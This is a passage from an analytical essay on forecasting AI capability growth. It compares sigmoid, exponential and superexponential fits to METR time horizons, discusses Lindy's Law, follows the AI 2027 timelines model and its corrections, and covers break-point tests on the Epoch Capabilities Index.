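With γ₁ and γ₂, the trend has six parameters under the first two forms and 14 under the third. Two of the exponential version's six are redundant, since γ₁ and γ₂ have the same effect as δ₂ and θ₂. Ge and colleagues fit these models directly to the systems' passes and failures, which also requires a success slope for each system. They then compare all the curves by mean squared error, in squared minutes.

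| Trend model | Parameters in the trend | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 3 | 27 |
| Base times reasoning, sigmoid | 6 | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 2 | 340 |
| Base times reasoning, B-spline | 14 | 512 |
| Base times reasoning, exponential | 6 | 2,875 |

The single sigmoid is typically off by 5 minutes and METR's exponential by 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues say their comparison with METR's curve is not rigorous, because their model has more parameters, and not fair, because the fits optimise different things. Only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise the error reported in the table.

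When γ₂ is close to zero, the exponential version in the last row reduces to METR's exponential, so some choice of its parameters has an error of about 340 or less. The reported error is more than eight times that because the fitting procedure optimized a different quantity. The table's ranking therefore doesn't show whether exponential or sigmoid growth describes the horizons better.

In the six-parameter sigmoid version, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026, four months after the paper's date. But the eventual plateau is an assumption of the model, because a product of two sigmoids has a ceiling whatever the data look like. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that progress in their model has to level off without another breakthrough.

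### Two ceilings with the same early curve

The same difficulty arises whenever someone estimates a ceiling before growth has clearly slowed. Well below its ceiling, a sigmoid is nearly exponential. Its growth rate is the initial rate times (1 − h/γ), where h is the current level and γ is the ceiling, so at 5 percent of the ceiling it grows only 5 percent more slowly than an exponential would. The data contain no information about γ beyond that small shortfall.

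Suppose two sigmoids start at one hour with nearly the same growth rate, but one has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other a ceiling of 1,000 hours. The table gives time in units of the initial doubling time.

| Doubling times elapsed | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 1.13 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 1.5 |
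| 8 | 72 | 204 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 5.6 |

After four doubling times the curves differ by 13 percent, although one ceiling is ten times the other. It takes about seven doubling times for them to differ by a factor of two, which is the usual uncertainty about a single time horizon, and by then the lower curve has already passed its inflection point at 6.6. Telling the ceilings apart is harder in practice, because an analyst must also estimate the growth rate from the data, and slightly faster early growth can hide a lower ceiling.

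A few points at the end of the series can therefore move the inflection point a long way. Ge and colleagues say that METR also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. The June 2025 date also depends on horizons between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* warns against drawing large conclusions about AI timelines from this range because it contains so few tasks.

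### The forecast against later measurements

One measurement above the implied ceiling was public before the paper appeared. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview from early January, gives a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the paper's 15 systems. This figure could not refute a ceiling of 3.7 hours on its own, because the estimate was so uncertain. METR reported that the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval on the original suite was 4.4 times the estimate. If the estimate were instead twice the true horizon, the true horizon would be 2.4 hours.

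Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, is much harder to reconcile with the single sigmoid. The paper used METR's original suite, and the move to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, so a fair comparison should raise the sigmoid's ceiling similarly, to between 4.8 and 5.7 hours. Opus 4.6 is above that range even without the public tasks, at 7.2 hours. It falls within the range only if Barry's correction for errors in the human times is also applied, which gives 5.3 hours. METR's logistic success curve doesn't explain the excess either. With isotonic regression, *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* gives 1.6 hours for o3, 1.8 for GPT-5 and 6.2 for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. These measurements are imprecise, but precise enough to make a turning point in June 2025 very unlikely.

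The six-parameter version is harder to test. Ge and colleagues report that its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. METR's 2025 line reaches 4 to 5 hours in June 2026, when the reasoning term is at half its final size. If base capability has almost stopped growing by then, the plateau is at most twice that, or roughly 8 to 10 hours.

Opus 4.6 exceeded that level five months before the two forecasts were due to diverge. METR's line had predicted only 3.2 hours for it, so the result counts against both forecasts. However, a factor-of-two error in the measurement could still put the model below the plateau. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, which is harder to reconcile with a plateau of 10 hours, though 16 hours is at the limit of what METR can measure reliably.

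METR's line would not be twice as high as the plateau until the second half of 2027, when it would reach 16 to 20 hours, so the original task suite could not have settled the paper's comparison. Longer tasks might settle it. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still described capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly.

Forecasters who expected fast growth also predicted too little of it. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a forecaster who had since joined METR reviewed predictions for 2026 made on 14 January. A month later, the software engineering predictions already seemed much too conservative.

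### The argument from saturation

The failure of one sigmoid doesn't refute the general argument. Nothing grows exponentially forever, and a long exponential may consist of several technologies that each saturate. In the airspeed record, for example, propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved until they reached their limits, and a better design took over. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next design. An extrapolation from the middle of that history would have been right for decades and then badly wrong.

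AI may be following the same pattern, with reasoning as the latest technology. One commenter in the discussion of *METR Time Horizons* sees this in the 80 percent horizons, which appear to stagnate after GPT-4, climb quickly as developers scale up reinforcement learning, and return to the earlier slope after o3. If that interpretation is right, extending the fast growth since 2024 means assuming another gain as large as the one from reasoning.

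Ge and colleagues formalize the stacking argument. They multiply k sigmoids whose inflections are evenly spaced in time and prove that the product first grows like e^(kx), where x is time, and levels off after the last inflection. Growth slows in between as the sigmoids saturate one by one, so with four sigmoids the growth rate falls in stages from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0.

Growth from a fixed stack of technologies therefore slows long before it stops. Growth stays steady only if new technologies keep arriving. METR's trend appears to have sped up in 2024, so if the stacking picture is right, a new component arrived around then. No curve fitted to past horizons can show whether another will follow, so Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field.

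### How long a trend should be expected to last

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that knowing a trend will level off doesn't help us predict when. He lists forecasters who predicted a leveling off too early. Official forecasters kept predicting that solar installations would level off while they kept growing, and United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would flatten. Alexander puts the June 2025 sigmoid at the top of the list. He chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they show that people sometimes predict a leveling off too early, but not how often such predictions are right.

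He thinks the best way to predict when growth will slow is to understand what drives it. For anyone who can't, he proposes Lindy's Law, the rule that on average a process will continue for about as long as it already has. Counting the trend from 2019 gives about seven more years, with a 22 percent chance that it ends within two.

There is a good argument for this rule. Suppose that a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. A long run is then evidence that the chance is low. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that such uncertainty naturally gives older things longer expected futures, even if the risk of ending is constant or rises with age. If every possible rate is equally likely beforehand, the probability of lasting at least another Y times the present age is

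1/(1 + Y)

Setting Y to 2/7 gives 7/9, which leaves Alexander's 22 percent.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in *Nature* in 1993, arguing that an observer has no reason to think the present is a special moment in a phenomenon's life. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that this argument works only if the observer doesn't know the phenomenon's age. Once the age T is known, the probability that the phenomenon lasts at least YT longer is Π((1 + Y)T)/Π(T), where Π(T) is the probability, judged beforehand, that such a phenomenon lasts at least T. This equals Gott's formula for every age only if Π(T) is proportional to 1/T, which means lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution. John D. Cook's *The Lindy effect* (2012) points out that the risk of ending is then inversely proportional to age. In Alexander's case, the risk would be one in seven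 per year now and one in fourteen after another seven years.

Caves concludes that the formula is suitable only for phenomena with no identifiable time scale. In 1996 it gave the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, a 10 percent chance of winning by 2005. Anyone who knew that about 30 teams compete for the title each year could have estimated 26 percent. The White Sox won in 2005. AI development also has time scales, such as how fast companies can build data centres and how long investors will pay for them. Alexander mentions forecasters who use this information and think the present rate of scaling can last another few years, and he offers Lindy's Law only to people who don't trust those forecasters.

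Even for those people, the 22 percent makes the rule look more definite than it is. Alexander says "on average" in one place and "median" in another. Under Gott's formula, the median remaining time equals the present age, but the mean is infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that lifetimes must follow a steeper power law if the mean is to equal the present age. The chance of lasting at least another Y times the present age is then 1/(1 + Y)².

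The starting date matters even more. Alexander says a trend's age should be measured from the last time the trend changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning systems. Measured from o1-preview's release, the current trend was only 20 months old in May 2026.

| Trend dated from | What equals the present age | Median time remaining | Chance of a change within two years |
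|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Median | 7 years | 22% |
| 2019 | Mean | 2.9 years | 40% |
| September 2024 | Median | 20 months | 55% |
| September 2024 | Mean | 8 months | 79% |

All four rows are defensible readings of the same rule. Testing the rule directly would require many capability trends with known lifetimes, to see whether those lifetimes follow a power law at all. Alexander admits he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

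In May 2026, a forecaster who started from Opus 4.6 and assumed a doubling time of four months would have expected month-long tasks in about a year. Gott's formula gives a 13 percent chance that the trend changes before then if the trend began in 2019, and a 38 percent chance if it began with o1-preview. The formula doesn't predict whether growth will speed up or slow down, and the change in 2024 sped it up.

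## The superexponential curves of AI 2027

A trend can also bend upwards. The best-known forecast that allows for this accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI systems automate coding at a leading company in March 2027 and reach superintelligence later that year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the statistical model behind the coding date. The model starts from METR's time horizons and relies on several judgements, the most important of which is how much faster each doubling is than the one before.

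### From METR's horizons to a superhuman coder

The milestone is a "superhuman coder". The company that built one could use 5 percent of its computing budget to run 30 copies for every human research engineer it employs, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends METR's 80 percent horizon until it reaches the length required for a superhuman coder. A simulation runs thousands of times, drawing most of the inputs at random each time. The table gives their medians, with 80 percent intervals in brackets and required horizons in working time.

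| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Required 80% horizon | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Starting doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that growth is superexponential | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that growth is slower than exponential | 10% | 10% |
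| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |

Only the first row comes directly from METR, which measured 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The doubling time is a compromise between METR's estimates, which range from 7 months for the trend since 2019 to 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified. Lifland's required horizon began as six months, his guess for real coding work measured by how long the best people take. He multiplied it by 20 to apply it to an extension of METR's tasks, with people timed by METR's method.

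The simulation also assumes that AI systems speed up AI research. It measures progress in months of work at the 2024 pace, and each of those months takes less calendar time as automation advances. Lifland's median estimates are that algorithmic progress is about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder exists. Even the runs labelled exponential therefore grow faster than exponentially in calendar time.

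With Lifland's inputs, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027, and the 80 percent interval ran from October 2025 to 2039. His second method, which he trusted more, gave December 2028. It starts from the date when AI systems match the best humans on METR's RE-Bench problems. It then adds time, mostly guessed, for everything the benchmark leaves out, such as six months to learn to work without outside feedback and three to handle large codebases.

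Lifland and Jurkovic then adjusted for factors outside both methods. Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, while three professional forecasters at FutureSearch had a median of 2033. The year 2027 was among the most likely single years but earlier than any of these medians.

### An infinite horizon on a finite date

In a superexponential run, each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the last. Call that fraction d and the first doubling time D₀. The doublings take D₀, D₀(1 − d), D₀(1 − d)² and so on, and the first n of them take

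T(n) = D₀·(1 − (1 − d)^n)/d

However large n gets, this total stays below D₀/d. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. Solving for the horizon at time t, with a starting horizon of H₀, gives

H(t) = H₀·(1 − d·t/D₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − d))

The exponent is negative, so H(t) goes to infinity as t approaches D₀/d. With d at 0.1, the 7.4 doublings from one hour to one working month take 5.4 times the initial doubling time instead of 7.4 times.

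Lifland and Jurkovic set d to 0.1 in every superexponential run. With a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029. For other values of d, the table shows how many months the horizon takes to grow from 15 minutes to each of their two required horizons. It leaves out research automation and the extra time for speed and cost.

| d | 1.5 working months | 10 working years | Infinite horizon |
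|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 45 | 73 | never |
| 0.05 | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 0.08 | 32 | 42 | 56 |
| 0.10 | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.15 | 24 | 28 | 30 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 22 | 23 |

Lifland's required horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. Under exponential growth, this difference moves the date by more than two years, but with d at 0.1 it moves the date by eight months, and with d at 0.2 by only two months. A superexponential curve makes the date depend much less on how capable a superhuman coder has to be, which is hard to judge, and much more on d, which is at least as hard.

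The note on METR's site finds that the project's forecasts are highly sensitive to this parameter, on which there is little data. According to the note, changing the parameter can move the forecast date of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

### Whether the curve has to bend

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. The project paid him $500 for the mistakes he found, and late that year *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answered the critique in detail.

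titotal argued that the grounds for superexponential growth were weak. The original write-up had two main ones. Going from one-month to two-month tasks seemed a smaller step for people than going from one day to two, and METR's doubling time had been shorter since 2024. A footnote added that companies now release AI systems sooner after training them. The project agreed that the footnote's argument was flawed. It also conceded that its thinking had been underdeveloped and that the recent speed-up was not strong evidence. But it concluded that 45 percent had been too low a probability for superexponential growth, not too high, and it gave two theoretical arguments.

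The first argument, which Kwa and colleagues had also made, starts from the definition of a time horizon. Suppose an AI system can do every task that expert humans can do, with at least 80 percent success. No task is then too long for it, however many years a human would need, so its 80 percent horizon is infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such a system ever arrives, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential.

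This depends on measuring a task by the time humans take. If length measured difficulty in some absolute sense, there could always be tasks too hard for any system. Even when length is measured in human time, success might fall below 80 percent on extremely long tasks. Lifland thinks that less likely, partly because of a thought experiment about human coders sped up 100 times. They could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt had a 2 percent chance of success and the coders could recognise a success, they would succeed 87 percent of the time.

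Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a similar case for software tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI system that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can in principle finish a task of any length. According to the post, AI systems are already well into the superexponential stage on such tasks, but they still have trouble recognising their mistakes on many others.

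The argument from infinite horizons is sound, but it doesn't establish when the trend will bend upward or give a value for d. The trend could stay exponential up to horizons of several years and bend only just before the horizon becomes infinite. Lifland accepts that this is conceivable, though he expects the bend to show earlier.

Lifland's second argument is about where the curve starts to bend. Very short tasks mostly require specialised knowledge, while very long ones depend more on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, so improving them should lengthen horizons quickly. To quantify this, he estimated how hard various increases in horizon would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave a d of about 0.07, and comparing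 one to four weeks with one to four years gave about 0.3.

With a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months under the first value and 15 months under the second. The two values also suggest that d should rise as horizons lengthen, so a constant d bends the curve too much early on relative to later. Lifland looked for a better formula but found none as simple. He kept the old one and lowered d to 0.08 for the next version, mainly because 0.3 fitted the past badly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends. He considers these intuitions weak evidence, but gives them weight because there is so little other evidence.

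### Running the model backwards

titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025. The superexponential curve missed METR's earlier measurements, and the research speed-up fell below 1, as if AI systems had once slowed research down.

The project traced both problems largely to a bug. At the halfway point to a superhuman coder, the code multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the excesses over 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1 back, which gives 1.87. Fixing the bug delayed the median date by nine months, and it made the superexponential curve fit the past much better and the exponential curve fit it worse. The response attributes the good fit partly to luck, because nobody had checked it before publication.

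A rough calculation without research automation is consistent with this. Extrapolated back 72 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-2, the superexponential curve gives an 80 percent horizon of 1.7 seconds, and an exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time gives 0.014 seconds. METR's data imply an 80 percent horizon of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for GPT-2, so the superexponential curve is too high by a factor of about four and the exponential is too low by a factor of about 30. But this is a weak argument for d = 0.1, because an exponential with a longer doubling time would also fit, and Moss's comparison showed that curves that fit equally well can reach the same horizon years apart.

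### The missing starting horizon

The limit D₀/d does not depend on the starting horizon. titotal objected that lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds would not change the date when the horizon becomes infinite.

Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because he thinks the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI systems are. If AI systems had been one doubling behind, with a horizon of 7.5 minutes, their next doubling would have taken 5 months instead of 4.5. The whole curve would shift five months to the right.

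That answer covers a world with weaker AI systems, but not a measurement error. If METR's horizons were all twice their true length, the observed doubling time would still be 4.5 months and the infinite horizon would still be 45 months away. Reaching ten working years would take one more doubling, which at that point on the curve lasts less than a month, compared with 4.5 months on an exponential. titotal wanted the simulation to include uncertainty about the starting horizon, and the project thought this would make little difference. That is correct, but only because this curve makes the date so insensitive to the measurement.

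### Judgement presented as a fit

For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the best RE-Bench scores and found that AI systems would reach 1.5, about the level of the best humans, sometime in 2026. The fit needed a ceiling, which they set at around 2.0 by judgement. titotal pointed out that the simulation did not use the fitted date. Instead, Lifland had entered an interval from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic one from August 2025 to November 2026.

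The project defended adjusting a fit by judgement, and Lifland had thought that this fit contained too little uncertainty. Such an adjustment is reasonable for a logistic curve with an unknown ceiling, but a reader of the original page could easily have thought that the forecast came from the fit. The project clarified the page, agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point, and dropped that step from the next version.

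It also apologised for a graph in which Kokotajlo, who leads the project, and Scott Alexander had shown new METR results beside a curve labelled as the *AI 2027* prediction. They had described the results as consistent with that curve, but neither method had produced it. The curve assumed that each doubling was 15 percent easier than the last, instead of 10 percent, and a coding error made it rise too fast in 2025. Results that matched the curve therefore did not test the published model.

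titotal concluded that people should not base decisions on a model with so little theoretical or empirical support. The project answered that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. All the corrections together moved Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent. This leaves 2027 plausible, as the project says. But the median moved by 27 months without any new measurement of an AI system. The largest single change, 13 months, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to software research.

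### Why the dates moved

In December 2025, the project replaced both methods with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new milestone is an automated coder, an AI system so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland considers this somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder. The November 2026 forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher, a milestone reached when a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. Because these milestones differ, the table's rows are not strictly comparable.

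| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

New data explain little of the delay during 2025. The project had lengthened its doubling time to between 5.5 and 6 months, but says that newly released systems were not the main reason. The newest evidence was also ambiguous. GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025, up from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15. That implies a doubling time of about seven months if counted from Sonnet's release in February, or four if counted from the forecasting model's publication in April, when the simulation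 starts.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the shift in April 2026. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, because new systems such as Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend, METR's new task suite gave a steeper one, and they had analysed the existing data further. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

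A rough calculation can separate the effects. It starts from a one-hour horizon, sets d at 0.08 and ignores research automation. With the old inputs, an automated coder is 45 months away. Changing only the doubling time shortens this to 32 months, and changing only the required horizon shortens it to 41. Most of the shift in Kokotajlo's forecast therefore probably came from the change in doubling time, and new data were only one reason for that change. Opus 4.6 shortened his forecast through both its measured horizon and his impression of how useful it was.

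By August the project had lost some confidence in using time horizons to set its dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs and people disagree so much about superexponential growth. They add two alternatives, one of which extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

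The simplest form of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and a required uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32 adds less than four months. Today's uplift matters much more. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers biased downwards, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. Starting from 1.04 puts the automated coder in spring 2030, and starting from 4 puts it in September 2027. The new method depends less on d, but it adds a dependence on today's uplift, which is hard to measure.

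Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results. It also states that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts were unclear on this, so the old and new dates may differ partly because the question changed.

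The November forecast followed new evidence from METR's review of Anthropic, not new data on time horizons. METR found that progress there was about twice as fast as before and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50 percent, and Lifland had written that his original 2030 median for a superhuman coder looked better than the model's median of December 2028.

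METR's estimate is evidence about research automation, the other source of acceleration in the original model, but is little evidence about d. It also comes from one company, and outsiders can't check all of it. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which could determine whether the speed-up continues. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Lifland and his co-authors say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

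### Grading the scenario

The project has also compared the scenario with events. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. A later note raised this to about 75 percent, and the August update gives a range of 70 to 90 percent. Most qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule. The scenario was less accurate for mid-2026, when it predicted that China would be consolidating its AI projects.

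The grade depends on how one combines the predictions. In February, averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. That difference is as large as the later rise from 65 to 75 percent. The August grading also dropped some old predictions and revised its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research at the start.

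AI 2027 described faster progress than its authors' median forecasts, so they expected a grade below 100 percent. The scenario puts the superhuman coder 23 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median of 2028, taken as the middle of the year, was 39 months away, or 59 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland's median of 2030 corresponds to 37 percent. On this measure, a pace of 65 percent was slightly faster than Kokotajlo expected and much faster than Lifland expected.

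The authors also use the grade to forecast, by stretching the timeline for the rest of the scenario. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, they calculate, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent in early 2028. This assumes that the remaining events will happen as described, only later. Nobody has been able to grade the scenario's most dramatic claim, that coding automation leads to superintelligence within a year.

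A grade for 2025 also could not show whether growth was superexponential. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months, an exponential curve reaches 70 minutes by February 2026. A superexponential curve with d at 0.1 reaches 78 minutes, and the difference is far too small for METR to detect. By April 2027 the two curves would be at 10 and 38 hours, but 38 hours is beyond the reliable range of TH1.1.

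## Testing whether progress on capability indices has sped up

Time horizons become unreliable once AI systems can do nearly all of METR's tasks. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, so that harder tests still measure progress after AI systems master the easier ones. Analysts have used such indices to argue that progress sped up across the industry in 2024, and again at Anthropic from October 2025. Both claims rest on the ratio of the slopes fitted before and after a break in the trend. This ratio depends on the date chosen for the break and on what a unit of the index means.

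### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Anson Ho and colleagues, of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles item response theory, but uses average scores on whole benchmarks instead of answers to single questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of AI system m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's success curve. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. With a slope of 1, a system scores 73 percent if its capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty and 88 percent if it is two units above.

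An index can compare two systems that have no benchmark in common if a third system shares a benchmark with each. Suppose an old system scores 27 percent on an easy benchmark and a middle system scores 73 percent. If that benchmark's slope is 1, the middle system is two units ahead. On a harder benchmark, the middle system scores 12 percent and a new system scores 50 percent. If that slope is also 1, the new system is two units ahead of the middle system and four ahead of the old one. If the harder benchmark's slope were 2, the second gap would be only one unit. Estimating that slope requires testing several systems on both benchmarks and comparing the gaps between them on each.

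Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out systems tested on three or fewer benchmarks. They then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch's public index stretches and shifts the scale, so GPT-5 scores about 150 on it.

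The method has some known weaknesses. Few systems have done well on the newest benchmarks, so the fit probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions. A single number also hides specialisation. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude systems do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

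### From an index score to a 17-week horizon

The frontier trend of 0.55 units a year has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending it gives a score of around 4.4 by October 2028. To make that number easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues related the index to METR's time horizons, using about 60 percent of the systems that had both measures:

h = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

With h in minutes, the formula gives a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5. On the remaining 40 percent of systems, it accounted for 85 percent of the variation in log horizons. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median share of variation accounted for was 62 percent.

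For October 2028, the converted horizon is 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, not working weeks. Adding three years of growth at 0.45 or 0.67 units a year to GPT-5's score reproduces both ends of the interval. But the same calculation at 0.55 gives about 8 weeks, and converting a score of 4.4 gives 11, so the central figure of 17 looks too high. Even 8 calendar weeks is about 1,330 hours of work, or eight of METR's working months.

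The interval reflects uncertainty about the trend in the index but not about the conversion from index scores to time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted that conversion to horizons of a few hours at most, then applied it to horizons of more than a thousand hours. If its coefficient of 3.69 were 10 percent lower and GPT-5's horizon stayed the same, the projected horizon for 2028 would be 46 percent shorter.

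Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest, in which a line fitted to data up to the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately chose the hardest cutoff for the forecast, just before the first reasoning systems appeared, and every system that set a record afterwards was a reasoning system. A single backtest can't show how often such misses happen, but this one suggests that the slope had changed.

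### Fitting a line with a break in it

A break-point fit allows the slope to change once:

C = a + s·x + δ·max(0, x − τ)

The trend rises by s units a year until date τ and by s + δ afterwards. An analyst can fix τ in advance, for example at the release of o1-preview, or try every date and keep the one that fits best.

Ho and colleagues used a computer search to locate the break, which they found in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95. Epoch later estimated a similar change in its public index, with growth about 90 percent faster after April 2024 and fairly constant since then.

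Both slopes lie outside the single line's confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67, so the choice between one line and two affects the forecast more than that interval would lead one to expect. The table shows when the score would reach 4.4 at each slope, starting from GPT-5 in August 2025.

| Slope used | Units per year | Date for a score of 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 0.352 | July 2030 |
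| Single line | 0.55 | October 2028 |
| After the break | 0.689 | February 2028 |

A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because setting δ to zero turns it into a straight line. An ordinary significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce an improvement as large as the observed one, assuming that the analyst chose the date beforehand. Searching for the best-fitting date makes a large improvement by chance more likely. At the usual 5 percent level, three independent tests would have a 14 percent chance of at least one false alarm, and ten would have a 40 percent chance. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so trying 50 dates raises the error rate much less than 50 independent tests would, but the rate is still above 5 percent.

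Counting the break date τ as one more parameter doesn't fully solve the problem, because if the true slope never changes, τ has no effect on the curve and the standard theory behind the test no longer applies. A fairer test simulates many datasets from the fitted straight line with the observed amount of scatter, finds the best break in each, and counts how often the improvement in fit is at least as large as in the real data.

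Ho and colleagues ran a similar test with a simpler rule, which flags an acceleration when the ratio of the two slopes exceeds a threshold. In simulated data with moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months when all systems began to improve twice as fast. But when nothing had changed, it still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend it only for flagging cases for further study.

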